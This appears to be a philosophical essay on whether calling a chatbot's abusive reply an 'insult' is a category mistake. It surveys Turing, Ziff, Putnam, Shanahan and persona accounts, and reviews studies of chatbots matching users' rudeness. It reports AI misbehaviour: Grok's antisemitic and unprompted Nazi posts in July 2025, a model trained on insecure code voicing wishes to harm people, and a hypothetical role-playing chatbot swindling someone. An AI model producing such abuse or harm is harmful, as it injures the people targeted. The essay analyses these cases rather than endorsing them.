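Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, argued in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) against relying on ordinary usage to decide whether machines think. If usage fixed the meanings of "machine" and "think", he wrote, a Gallup poll could settle the question, which is absurd. He replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to work out which is which. Turing called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", so he and Wittgenstein agreed that something was wrong with it. But he expected the problem to pass, and predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Turing's article appeared in the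 journal *Mind*, which Ryle edited.

Half of Turing's forecast has come true. People do talk about machines thinking, but they can still expect to be contradicted, for example by the charge that they are making a category mistake. Turing offered the forecast as a conjecture about how words would be used, not as an argument that machines would think.

Some of Ryle's contemporaries argued from the ordinary meanings of words. W. Mays, in *Can Machines Think*, started from the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s definition of a machine and observed that people usually think of machines as having no private life, consciousness or will. He quoted a Professor Jefferson's remark that when people say that wireless valves think, "we may despair of language". Such an argument is weak because a dictionary records what speakers believed about machines when its editors collected their examples. If the word "machine"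 implies "has no will", then calling Grok a machine assumes what the argument is supposed to prove.

### Robots that could not die

The philosopher Paul Ziff argued that robots cannot have feelings because they are not alive. Douglas Long, who returned to Ziff's 1959 essay in *Why Machines Can Neither Think nor Feel* (1994), quotes its main claim: robots are mechanisms, and "Only living creatures can literally have feelings." Ziff's evidence was partly linguistic. He wrote that there could be a broken-down robot, but not a dead one. Okamoto (2018), in *「ロボットの感情」論叢*, a study of the debate, points out that the argument does not depend on the state of technology. Making a robot more intelligent would not make it alive, so Ziff gives the charge of a category mistake a basis that technical progress would not remove, unlike Aytekin's remarks about "current" systems.

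J. J. C. Smart, the critic of Ryle's test for categories, replied to Ziff with an example from Genesis. If the story were true, Adam and Eve would be artefacts, yet nobody would infer that they felt nothing. This reply works against the view that a manufactured thing cannot have feelings, but Ziff could answer that Adam and Eve were alive, even though they were made.

Putnam also discussed an argument that Ziff had made in conversation. Suppose something looks and grows like a flower, but we take it apart and find gears and tiny furnaces. We would say "what a clever mechanism", not "what an unusual plant". On this argument, structure decides whether a thing is alive, however it behaves. Putnam answered that plants are a special case because they don't do much. Behaviour and its organisation naturally count for more with things that act like animals or people. He imagined two artefacts with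 the same psychology, one made of soft protoplasm-like stuff and the other of hardware. On Ziff's view, English speakers would have to call the first conscious and the second not conscious. Putnam, as an English speaker, found no such requirement.

He added an argument that bears on the fourth step of the charge. If the meanings of the words ruled out a living robot, nobody could imagine a robot in love, any more than they can imagine a married bachelor. Readers of science fiction imagine one easily. So the claim that a robot is alive may be false, but it isn't a contradiction. The test is rough, since people will also say they can imagine travelling back in time and preventing their own birth. Still, anyone defending the charge now has to show what the contradiction is.

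Even if Ziff was right about feelings, it would take another premise to get from there to insults, which people can deliver coldly.

### A decision instead of a discovery

Putnam's paper also discusses an early version of the reflection premise, which he called the phonograph-record argument. On this view, a robot plays back behaviour as a record plays music, and people who laugh at a robot's joke are really enjoying its programmer's wit. Putnam replied that the argument fails for robots that learn. If a robot grows up among people and eventually invents a joke, its maker invented only "a system which could one day produce new jokes". Such arguments also rely on a robot's being an artefact whose designer chose its behaviour in advance. Putnam pointed out that people might conceivably discover the same about themselves, and that they would not conclude that they had never been conscious.

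Putnam rejected the arguments on both sides and proposed that the question "Are robots conscious?" calls "for a decision and not for a discovery". The decision is whether to treat robots as fellow members of the linguistic community. Until people decide, he thought, the statement that robots are conscious is neither true nor false. He favoured admitting robots to the community, because discriminating by how soft or hard a body's parts are seemed to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

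If the same went for insults, critics and defenders of chatbot talk would both be mistaken, since each side thinks it is stating a fact. Putnam's view also faces Williamson's argument against meaningful statements that lack a truth value. It is not obvious, either, that the community makes a decision at all. Rogers Albritton, who commented on the paper at the time, thought Putnam "too ready to give robots the vote", but didn't doubt that people might "helplessly" accept a robot that talked incessantly. People who argue with chatbots and thank them seem to have started doing so in much this way, without first deciding whether they should.

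Putnam's robots were also much more like people than chatbots are. He stipulated that they obey the same psychological laws as human beings, so all the facts about their psychology were known and only the decision remained. Many such facts about chatbots are still unknown.

### Brains, computers and "sort of" believing

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker revived the Wittgensteinian argument in 2003, mainly against neuroscientists who write that the brain believes, decides or sees. They called this a mereological fallacy, meaning that it ascribes to a part what makes sense only of the whole, as if one said that an aeroplane's engines fly. Their *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006) extended the criticism to computers. They hold that ascribing thought to a computer is also a mistake, though not a mereological one, since a computer isn't part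 of an animal. In their view, computers store information as filing cabinets do and produce results as slide rules do. To calculate in the literal sense, one must grasp concepts, know rules and understand operations, and computers "do not and cannot".

Bennett and Hacker's reason is that psychological words belong with the behaviour that warrants them. It makes no sense to ascribe thought to an oyster, because nothing would count as an oyster behaving thoughtfully. This argument applies well to the slide rule but not to a chatbot, as one of their own examples shows. They allow that a small girl believes, in an attenuated sense, that her father is a doctor. She says so, and when someone asks where the doctor is, she points to his office. She meets some of the normal criteria for the belief and not others. A chatbot also makes statements, answers questions about them and withdraws some of them.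 Bennett and Hacker could reply that the criteria apply only to animals, and much of their wording suggests this. But then their objection would depend on the chatbot not being an animal rather than on its lacking suitable behaviour, and they would need to show that a non-animal's verbal behaviour can't count.

Daniel Dennett defended the neuroscientists. In *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology* (2007), he accepted that no part of a brain has fully fledged beliefs, but held that a part can "sort of believe" something, as the child does. With his title, he also hints that philosophers who pronounce on what it makes sense to say are studying their own tribe without doing any fieldwork. He had an answer to regresses like Ryle's, too. In a passage of the reply reproduced in Better Movement's *Does The Brain Think?*, he explains a person's intelligence by less intelligent parts, and those by still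 less intelligent parts, until the parts are "so stupid that they can be replaced by a machine". The regress ends there because the last parts need no intelligence.

Bennett and Hacker objected. If a part of the brain sort of believes something, they asked, does that give it a reason to act, or only a sort of reason, for a sort of action? They joked that brains are also "sort of oceans", since they have waves. They have a point about explanation, because "sort of" doesn't help until someone says which of the usual consequences of believing still hold. It is fair to ask the same of anyone who says that Grok sort of insulted the minister. They could answer that the words were abusive, referred to her and fitted the conversation, but that Grok will not bear her a grudge.

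### What a change of usage can settle

Wittgenstein's coloured number, Mays's dictionary and Ziff's robot that breaks down but never dies all draw on what English speakers said, or found odd, at the time. Bennett and Hacker's case against thinking computers does too, as they acknowledge. They say they are describing the concepts that neuroscientists now use, which "places no constraint on conceptual innovation". If "Grok insulted the minister" were wrong only because English speakers don't talk that way, the objection would no longer hold once they did.

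However, a new use of a word can give it a new sense. Turing had to write "human computer" when he meant a person who did calculations by following fixed rules, because he also used "computer" for machines. The word now refers only to machines. Yet Bennett and Hacker could still deny in 2006 that computers literally calculate, and pointing out that the machines are called computers would not have refuted them. If "insulted" also gains a new sense, "Grok insulted the minister" will be true in that sense, but this will leave open whether Grok did what the columnist did.

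We can test whether the sense has changed by looking at which inferences speakers still draw. Someone who says that a laptop remembers a password doesn't expect a song to remind the laptop of it. If people who say that Grok insulted the minister also blame Grok and think it owes her an apology, they are using "insulted" in its old sense, and they may be wrong. If they infer only that the reply was abusive and about her, the sense has probably shifted, and a critic who calls the sentence a category mistake has misunderstood them.

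A change in usage cannot answer arguments that don't rest on usage. Long went beyond Ziff's appeal to usage and looked for a deeper reason in the nature of nonliving things. If he is right that having a mind depends on being alive, and if insulting someone takes a mind, no new way of talking will enable a chatbot to insult the minister. Aytekin's claim that language models have no intentions is also about the models, not about English. Putnam thought that a community's acceptance would help to make such a sentence true, but he said this only of robots whose psychology already matches ours. People would have to discover whether a chatbot's psychology does.

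## Which thing is said to speak: model, chatbot or character

It may be a category mistake to say that a bare model insults someone, even if it is not a mistake to say this of the chatbot built around it. Critics of such descriptions often fail to distinguish the two. Aytekin, for example, denies that "current AI systems" can insult people, but supports this by describing how a model predicts text.

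### Knowing what comes next

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, of Imperial College London, distinguishes the model from the chatbot built on it. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he imagines that Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. Alice then asks BOT, a simple question-answering program built on a language model, and gets the same answer. She might say that both of them knew, but Bob understands that a person asked him, has some idea of what she wants to find out, and means to tell her. If she doubts him, he can look at a map. The bare model inside BOT only estimates which words are likely to come next.

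Shanahan is willing to say that a model knows which words are likely to follow others. But he argues that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" isn't the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and that "to confuse those two things is to make a profound category mistake". He points out that a model also predicts that "little" will follow "Twinkle, twinkle", yet nobody can know *that* twinkle twinkle little, because those words don't state anything.

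The test shows that these are two kinds of knowledge, but something can have both. A geography teacher can finish the sentence about Rwanda because she knows where Burundi is. Shanahan therefore needs another reason to deny that the bare model knows any geography. His reason is that it can't check its words against the world or against what other speakers say.

Shanahan then turns to the whole system and writes, "There is no category error here." He thinks it makes sense to suppose that BOT has beliefs, but that the supposition is false because BOT cannot use "true" and "false" in all the ways that people do. So he considers it a category mistake to attribute beliefs to the bare model, but only false to attribute them to a simple chatbot. "Grok insulted the minister" is about a chatbot, so his argument does not support calling that sentence a category mistake.

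### From the bare model to systems that act

In a short note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explains that his claim about models and belief is about the use of words. He was correcting the many readers who took him to mean that chatbots are nothing but text predictors and could never have beliefs. "Models do not literally have beliefs" is his shorthand for saying that "belief" is not always the right word for a model, even where it would be right for a person who said the same thing. Like the later Wittgenstein, he asks in what situations the word is ordinarily used. He gives the example of someone who wonders whether a pot is full, walks over, looks inside and then speaks or acts differently. A chatbot that only exchanges text can't do this.

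On this view, the need for caution comes in degrees. It is greatest for the bare model, which is entirely passive until someone builds it into something else. A simple chatbot does behave, and Shanahan is happy to say loosely that ChatGPT "thinks" a colleague wrote some paper. He sees less need for caution with systems that take in images, less again with systems that fetch web pages or run code, and least with those that control a robot or an avatar. Calling the number two "blue" is different, because nothing added to the number could make the word fit even slightly better.

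The leading chatbots of 2026 rank high on this scale. They accept images, search the web, run programs and carry out long tasks in other software, changing their approach when a step fails. Most have no body and cannot go and look at the pot themselves, but a user can show it to them through a phone's camera. Lacking a body also matters less for a remark about a minister than for one about a pot. If a chatbot calls her a hypocrite over her votes, it can look up her voting record, and it may withdraw the remark if the record doesn't support it.

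Shanahan would still be cautious. In the printed version of *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024), he considers a system that consults Wikipedia and revises its answers, and allows that "belief" is then "a little less misleading". But Alice learned to speak among people who share her world and way of life, and the system did not. Present chatbots didn't either, but a critic who relies on this difference has to explain why an insult depends on how the speaker learned to use words as well as on what the speaker can now do.

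Shanahan also says that a simple question-answering system does nothing that might count as intending to communicate. This is more directly relevant to insults than his remarks about belief are. He says that whether a system that can act in the world does anything of that kind depends on how its makers have built the language model into it.

### "It only predicts words"

Some defenders of the third step would dismiss this scale because, they say, a language model only predicts the next word, whatever engineers attach to it. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) reply in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that, by the same reasoning, a model only does arithmetic on long lists of numbers. People describe it as predicting words instead because developers adjusted those numbers to make it good at that. But in post-training, developers adjust the numbers further to make the model good at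 answering questions and telling jokes.

The three philosophers compare two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy after children played with it and its makers added colours and moulds to suit them. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers developed it to displace water and have hardly changed it since, so the philosophers still consider it a water displacer. A language model is like Play-Doh because its developers have reshaped it for its new use.

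They also argue that "it predicts the next word" leaves too much unexplained. A system trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice would both predict words, but only the first could answer questions well about 1970s pitchers, and only the second could explain how to whisk an egg. Explaining this difference requires describing what each has learned about how words fit together in its subject.

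None of this shows that a chatbot intends anything, since Play-Doh also has a function but no intentions. The argument from function may even count against the claim that chatbots insult people, because developers train most of them to be polite, and an insult would then be a malfunction. The three philosophers also leave open whether language models are sensitive to meaning. Shanahan, their main example of someone who reduces models to prediction, replied in his note that he had never meant to. He wished he had written that tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction, instead of "reduced to" it.

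In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) say that the argument from prediction would have to show that explanations by prediction compete with explanations by beliefs and desires, and that prediction is the better explanation. Explanations at different levels often don't compete. Activity in a columnist's brain explains why her fingers typed "liar", and so does her wish to hurt the minister. "Predicting text" is also a very general description that covers many more specific tasks. For example, predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is doing a sum, or at least something that can be learned by doing sums.

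Explaining a chatbot's replies in terms of prediction is not clearly better either. That explanation fits any reply after the fact, so it doesn't help anyone work out beforehand what the chatbot will write. Someone who says that the chatbot wants to provoke politicians can at least forecast that it will be rude about the next one.

The four philosophers defend this reasoning only for states such as belief and desire, which on some theories require little more than the right pattern of behaviour. They are more cautious about consciousness. If a chatbot writes that it is seething with contempt, its training on people's descriptions of contempt may fully explain the words, and in this case that explanation is a reason to doubt that it feels any. So "it only predicts words" is a weak argument that chatbots lack intentions and a better argument that they lack felt contempt, but an insult doesn't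 require felt contempt.

### Four candidates for "it"

Someone who says "it insulted her" may be referring to a mathematical function, a running chatbot, a character or a company.

The company that makes a chatbot is the most familiar kind of speaker. When we say a newspaper insulted a minister, we understand that people at the newspaper chose the words. But a chatbot can give a reply that nobody at the company wrote or even saw. A court may still hold the company liable for the reply, but liability doesn't make the company its speaker.

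The charge of category mistake works best if the speaker is said to be the model, which is a mathematical function. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin 2026) reports three reasons that the philosopher David Chalmers has given for thinking that users do not talk to the model itself. A model is an abstract object, which need never run on any computer. It does not change during a conversation. When it runs, it behaves so differently in different conversations that no single description of its beliefs and aims would fit. While one user reads abuse of the minister, the same function may be helping another to write a flattering profile of her. Saying that the function insulted her really is like saying that the number two did, since both are mathematical objects, but people who complain about Grok are not complaining about a function.

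The running chatbot is harder to identify. It isn't a particular machine, because successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip can serve many conversations at once. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes that users talk to "quasi-agents", virtual entities tied to the thread of a conversation, whatever hardware runs it.

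Others think there is no speaker to find. Ben Schmidt's *You've never talked to a language model* (2023) calls it a "category error" to think that someone chatting with a chatbot is talking to some entity. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) points out that one name and one "I" on the screen can hide several model calls, a safety filter, a search tool and a database. It uses the term "deictic laundering" for inferring from a speaking role that something really has the states the "I" reports. This is a fair warning about the word "I", but it doesn't follow that nothing speaks, since a ministry also has many parts and can still issue statements.

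The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion, because each step of a conversation is a separate event and only the written record connects one step to the next. Even a short insult such as "The minister is a liar" takes several runs of the model, so something that lasted for a single run could have contributed only a word or so.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than the written record passes from step to step. As a model processes each token, it stores intermediate results that later steps use. In Llama 3 70B, which they estimate is less than a twentieth of the size of the leading models, the step after the first hundred tokens draws on 64,000 connections to earlier steps (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for each of 100 tokens), and each connection carries 128 numbers. Birch could answer that these results add nothing to the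 written record, because the model can recompute them from it. But the system doesn't normally start afresh at each word, and the step that produces "liar" depends on results stored when the model processed "minister".

### The character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) favour the character. They work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In their view, a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whom users mostly talk to. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the model but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with people in a story.

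Marks and colleagues draw part of their evidence from experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code. The model then expressed a wish to harm people, even in conversations unrelated to code. When the researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code, this no longer happened. Marks and colleagues explain that writing bad code nobody requested suggests a malicious character, whereas writing it on request suggests only an obedient one. If they are right, contempt for politicians could also be a character's trait and appear in many conversations with different users.

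Keeling and Street (2026) go further in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, arguing that such characters plausibly exist and have beliefs and intentions. They say Birch himself makes a "category error" by looking for the character inside a language model. They think the character arises in the exchange between the user and one or more models.

Their argument relies on Dennett's view that a thing has beliefs if ascribing beliefs to it is an efficient and reliable way to predict what it will do. They contrast chatbots with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If the castaway's brother joined him on the island and each tried to predict Wilson's behaviour from its supposed thoughts, the two men would have no reason to agree, because nothing the ball did could show either of them to be wrong. But two users who disagree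 about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can make the request and see.

Keeling and Street accept that this is not enough by itself. In a game of Dungeons and Dragons, one player may predict what another player's Ruthless Queen will do by considering what the Queen wants. But the Queen has no mind of her own, since the player's mind explains everything she does, as well as what happens when the game breaks off. They argue that a chatbot's character is different because there is no player behind it. Anthropic, in its short statement on the *persona selection model*, leaves open whether post-training also gives an AI goals and agency separate from those of its characters. If it does, the character may be no more of a speaker than the Queen. A critic who rejects Dennett's view of belief can also reject Keeling and Street's whole argument, since they do not try to prove that view.

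### Role play and make-believe

Other philosophers accept that there is a character but deny that it has a mind. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a chatbot as playing a part that the system prompt sketches and the conversation fills in. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, they compare it to an improviser who has not chosen a part beforehand. When a chatbot without private notes is asked to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, it doesn't pick one. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and it may name a different object if the user regenerates the final reply.

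Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot coaxed into abuse is playing a character, and that the model has no voice of its own for the abuse to reveal. The model can produce nasty characters because it learned from texts by all sorts of people, but "it is role-play all the way down". Shanahan later gives the example of an invented politician, Boris Frump. A model fresh from pre-training might be equally likely to complete "Boris Frump is a" with high praise or with a crude anatomical insult, so it would be odd to call either one the model's opinion.

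After post-training, the same model might reliably write "a well-known politician". Shanahan thinks this reflects what human raters approve of and is still not an opinion. But "Role play with large language models" is about models before post-training, and it says the distinction between the simulator and its characters may start to break down afterwards. Every major chatbot has had post-training. If one of them calls the minister a liar every time a user regenerates the reply, and in other conversations too, it is no longer like the player in twenty questions who never chose an object.

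Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that the users are the ones pretending. The example is ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by turning patients' remarks into questions. Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room while she used it. He thought people who reacted this way were deluded. Mallory suggests that she was more like someone who cries at the theatre. If she had really believed the program was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night.

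Mallory treats a chatbot's output as a prop, like a doll in a child's game. The words literally mean nothing, but players are meant to imagine that a character means something by them. "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false, but it is true in the game and a good way to find out when the film starts. "Grok insulted the minister" would likewise be literally false but true in the game. This account lets critics explain why a sentence they reject sounds normal, which the anomaly reading could not do.

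*Chatting with Bots* (2024) objects that Mallory's account treats advanced chatbots and pocket calculators alike. Mallory does say that people play the same sort of game with a calculator when they "ask" it for a sum, and that better chatbots are simply more convincing props. That seems to leave out a good deal, since a calculator cannot explain its answer or take it back when someone objects.

### Can a character insult a real minister?

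Fiction can be about real things. Mallory points out that *A Tale of Two Cities* is about the real Paris. So in a user's game with Grok, it may be true in the fiction that a character has insulted the real minister. Whether anyone has insulted her in reality depends on whether an insult is a communicative act or an effect on its victim. A communicative act may be like wedding vows exchanged on stage, which don't marry the actors, while an effect is more like a punch on stage, where one actor really does punch the other.

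Shanahan and colleagues give an example of the second sort. A chatbot that can send email might cheat someone out of money while playing a swindler, and it would be "little consolation" to the victim that the chatbot was only playing a role. The victim has lost the money whoever or whatever took it, so the harm is real, but this doesn't show that the chatbot lied.

*Chatbot Apologies: Beyond Bullshit* (2025), which held that chatbots can offer only rote apologies, also doubts that make-believe apologies would be good enough. Make-believe is useful when it guides people to facts. Imagining Italy as a boot helps people find the town of Crotone on the arch, an example Mallory takes from the philosopher Kendall Walton. But someone who is owed an apology wants more than information. Make-believe insults have a different problem, because the victim may not be playing. The user who asked for a comic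 roast knows it is a game, but the minister who reads the result in a newspaper has not joined in. Mallory concedes that a person who argues with a bot on Twitter isn't making believe either.

When a novelist uses a character to abuse a real minister, the novelist insults her. A user who requests the abuse, or an operator who writes a system prompt to provoke it, can be in much the same position. The hard case is when a chatbot's character abuses her though nobody asked it to. Keeling and Street could say that the character insulted her, since on their view it may have intended to. Mallory would have to say that nobody insulted her, even if she sincerely believes otherwise.

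## Whether a chatbot only reflects what its user writes

The reflection premise has two parts, one about users and one about training texts, and the first is easier to test. If a chatbot returns only what its user writes, any insult in a reply is the user's, and it hardly matters whether the speaker is a model, a chatbot or a character. ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, returned almost nothing but what its user wrote.

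### How ELIZA made a reply

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, works through the program's response to "You are very helpful". ELIZA looked up each word in a list of keywords and found "you". It also replaced "you" with "I", which produced "I are very helpful". It then tried the patterns stored under that keyword. The first required the words "I remind you of", so it failed. The second was (0 I ARE 0), where each 0 stands for any number of words, including none, and it matched. A rule attached to that pattern put the words after "are" at the end of a stock phrase, and ELIZA typed "What makes you think I am very helpful".

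This procedure does not depend on what "very helpful" means. A user who typed "You are an idiot" would have got the reply "What makes you think I am an idiot".

Even so, the user supplied only some of the words. The script that Weizenbaum printed with the article has four replies for this pattern, and ELIZA used them in rotation. The fourth is "Perhaps you would like to be", followed by the user's words. So a user who called ELIZA an idiot four times would have read "Perhaps you would like to be an idiot", which sounds like a retort. The user contributed "an idiot", Weizenbaum wrote the rest, and a counter determined when it appeared. But someone who called ELIZA a genius four times would have got the same reply with "a genius" in it, so the retort is hard to see as a response to abuse.

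### What a modern reply depends on

A present-day chatbot doesn't work from a list of stock phrases. Its reply is a sample from a probability distribution, which we can write as follows:

P(reply | w, s, c) = p(t₁ | w, s, c) × p(t₂ | w, s, c, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | w, s, c, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the reply, w is the model's weights (the connection strengths set by training), s is the system prompt, and c is the conversation so far, including anything the chatbot has looked up. Suppose the model gives "You" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, and then gives "clown" a probability of 0.1. The chance that the reply begins "You clown" is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. The software usually draws each token at random according to these probabilities, so the same input can produce different replies.

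The user controls only part of c. A hypothetical example shows how much that part matters. An operator runs two chatbots, A and B, under two system prompts, "Always be courteous" and "Match the user's tone". A user sends each chatbot a polite question and then the same question with "you useless idiot" added. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Replies that contain an insult (invented figures) | Polite message | Rude message |
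|---|---|---|
| A, "Always be courteous" | 0% | 2% |
| A, "Match the user's tone" | 0% | 30% |
| B, "Always be courteous" | 0% | 10% |
| B, "Match the user's tone" | 5% | 70% |

The rude message draws an insult 2% of the time in the first row and 70% of the time in the last. The user's words are the same in both rows, so the whole 68-point difference comes from the chatbot and the prompt. How much each contributes depends on which the operator changes first. Changing A's prompt first raises the rate by 28 points, and then replacing A with B adds another 40. Replacing A with B first adds only 8 points, and then changing the prompt adds 60.

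The user's rudeness raises the insult rate in every row, by 2 points in the first and 65 in the last, so its effect depends on the chatbot and the prompt. If chatbots only reflected their users, all four rows would be the same, and the last row would not show a 5% rate of insults to a polite user.

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a real experiment of this kind in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*. In July 2026 they gave eight models the same five-message conversations, 48 per model, in English and Chinese. Each conversation began with an ordinary request, such as help with code, and moved through frustration and insults to sustained abuse. After the last message, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended the exchange in 24 of its 48 conversations, typically with a remark like "I will leave the conversation here". Four models never ended it. Claude Fable 5 objected to the user's tone in 47 conversations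 and Gemini in none. Grok 4.5 continued with the task in 44, usually objecting to the tone as well.

Different models replied very differently to the same abuse. When Guey and colleagues shuffled the models' names at random 100,000 times, the rate at which models ended the conversation never varied as much between them as it did in the real data. The abuse clearly had an effect too, since no model ended a conversation in the first three turns. The researchers supplied no system prompt, but the companies may have added instructions, so the differences could come from the weights or from those instructions. The researchers didn't count how often the models returned the insults, so their figures can't fill in the table above.

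### Arguments over parking

A Lancaster University study, Tantucci and Culpeper's *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* (2026), examined returned insults using five real arguments over parking that bystanders or participants had filmed and put on YouTube. At each turn in an argument, the researchers gave ChatGPT 4.0 (version 1.2025.203) everything said so far and asked for "the most plausible response" by one named speaker to another. According to Desmarais (2026), in *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*, OpenAI replied that the model was GPT-4o, which is no longer available.

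The two linguists scored each turn for rudeness. They gave 2 points for a stock insulting construction, 1 for each rude word and 1 for aiming the remark at "you", and they adjusted the score for length. "Idiot" scores about 3 and "you fucking idiot" about 5. The model's turns scored roughly half a point lower than the real ones, mainly because the model swore less.

Tantucci and Culpeper found no clear difference between the model and the people in how closely each turn matched the rudeness of the one before, but the estimate is imprecise and allows for a gap of about half a point in either direction. The model's turns also got ruder as the arguments went on, by about a point every 15 turns, and eventually included "I swear I'll key your fucking car". The linguists think the accumulating conversation overrode the model's safeguards. A simpler possibility is that real arguments get ruder as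 they go on, so a model that predicted them well would too.

The model's more frequent use of implied insults is harder to explain as reflection. These insults, which the hearer has to work out, as with sarcasm, appeared in 27% of the model's turns and 9% of the human ones. In one dispute, a driver threatened to splatter another man's glasses over his face. The man swore at him, but for that turn the model wrote "Wow. Threatening people over parking — real tough guy, aren't you?" A woman joined the same dispute by saying "Excuse me" and asking someone to move. For her turn, the model wrote "Jesus, get a grip — it's a parking space, not a war zone." If the model had copied the people in the argument, its first reply would have been more abusive and its second more polite.

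The experiment doesn't support the claim in Lancaster University's announcement, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge". Nobody had insulted ChatGPT, and the linguists had asked it what a person in a car park would plausibly say, which is close to asking it to play a role. Tantucci and Culpeper stress that they asked it to respond to each turn, not to reproduce the original argument. According to Digital Today, the linguist Dan McIntyre, who has done similar research, cautioned that the results may not generalise beyond the particular conditions of the experiment. The study shows that the model could continue an argument in kind, but it is much weaker evidence about how a chatbot answers a user who is rude to it.

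### Grok's instructions in July 2025

xAI blamed three instructions for the abusive posts that Grok, a chatbot in public use, made in July 2025. One was the line about not being afraid to offend. Another told Grok to understand "the tone, context and language of the post" and "Reflect that in your response". The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. According to the company's explanation, which Willison reproduced, the instruction about tone in particular led Grok to stick to earlier posts in a thread when it should have refused. The company said the instructions also caused Grok to "reinforce any previously user-triggered leanings", including hate speech.

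xAI said that Grok had reflected its users because its system prompt instructed it to copy the tone of posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update behind this behavior was live for 16 hours before the company removed it. If xAI's explanation is right, much of the mirroring depended on a setting that the operator could turn on and off, like the second prompt in the invented example.

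In the Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is.'* (2025), Stanford law professor Nate Persily asked whether Grok's posts came from users' prodding or from flawed instructions. By xAI's account they came from both, because the instructions made the prodding effective. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* adds that the company blamed the system prompt, not the underlying model. But the model must have mattered too, because a three-line prompt doesn't contain the antisemitic material that Grok posted, and a model with different training might have refused to match an extremist's tone.

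The users' tone doesn't explain all of the posts either. Engadget notes that some of Grok's replies contained unprompted Nazi references. In another episode, Grok misidentified a person in a picture as someone called Cindy Steinberg and made antisemitic remarks about her. Grok acknowledged the mistake several times after users pointed it out. CBS News reported that it then kept making such remarks, sometimes in the same conversation, whereas a chatbot that only reflected the people correcting it would have stopped.

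### How closely chatbots match tone

Larger collections of conversations show some tone-matching, but not much. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 30,000 conversations with companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, taken from screenshots that users had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. Software scored each message from 0 to 1 for various emotions and kinds of harm. When a user's message scored one point higher for harassment, the chatbot's next reply scored 0.116 points higher on average. This slope was 0.113 for anger and 0.333 for joy, and it would be 1 if the chatbots matched their users' tone perfectly. Scoring errors probably lowered these slopes, but only very large errors could lower a slope of 1 this far.

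The screenshots aren't typical conversations, since people tend to post the ones they find shocking or funny. Companion chatbots also often play characters meant to go along with the user. Even so, their replies to abuse didn't always copy it. When one user swore at a chatbot, it didn't repeat the insult but answered with a line about screaming in rage and "WHAT IS YOUR PROBLEM?!"

Chatbots with other instructions have stayed calm. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers used chatbots to talk to people who had posted toxic comments, and 21% of the conversations involved trolling or hostility from the participants. The chatbots typically didn't react and kept encouraging them to reflect. After the researchers changed the chatbots' approach, the share of hostile conversations fell from 29% to 11%. The two groups of participants may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that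 users also adjust their tone to the chatbot's.

Most users aren't openly rude. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, classed users as rude in 0.9% of them and as blunt, giving terse commands with no softening, in 81.5%. If chatbots simply matched their users' tone, most of their replies would be curt.

None of these studies measures how often chatbots insult people who have been polite to them. To measure this, researchers would have to send polite messages to many chatbots and count the insulting replies. Grok's unprompted posts show that it happens, but they came from a single system during one bad week.

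### The user and the training texts

People who call chatbots mirrors often mean that they reflect their training texts, not the user. A linguistic anthropologist wrote in Fortune (2023) that they "hold up a mirror to human language", and Aytekin describes a mirror that shows the prejudices of a whole society. A chatbot that reflects its user should answer a polite user politely, but one that reflects its training texts may answer the same user with abuse that other people wrote years ago.

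There is some evidence that a chatbot's replies reflect its training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, reports that systems trained mainly on English tend to follow English-speaking norms of directness. A courteous user from a culture that values indirectness may therefore find a reply rude, even though neither the user nor the operator did anything to provoke it. The review also suggests that models have learned from their training data to associate rudeness with failed cooperation, as people do.

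A mirror is a poor comparison for how a model uses its training texts. A mirror shows only what is in front of it, whereas the training texts contain both praise and abuse of almost every kind of politician. Saying that a model reflects these texts doesn't explain which of them will shape a given reply. That depends on post-training, the system prompt, the conversation and chance. A model can also look up the voting record of a minister who took office after its training ended and use it to write an insult. Only the words and style of that insult come from the training texts.

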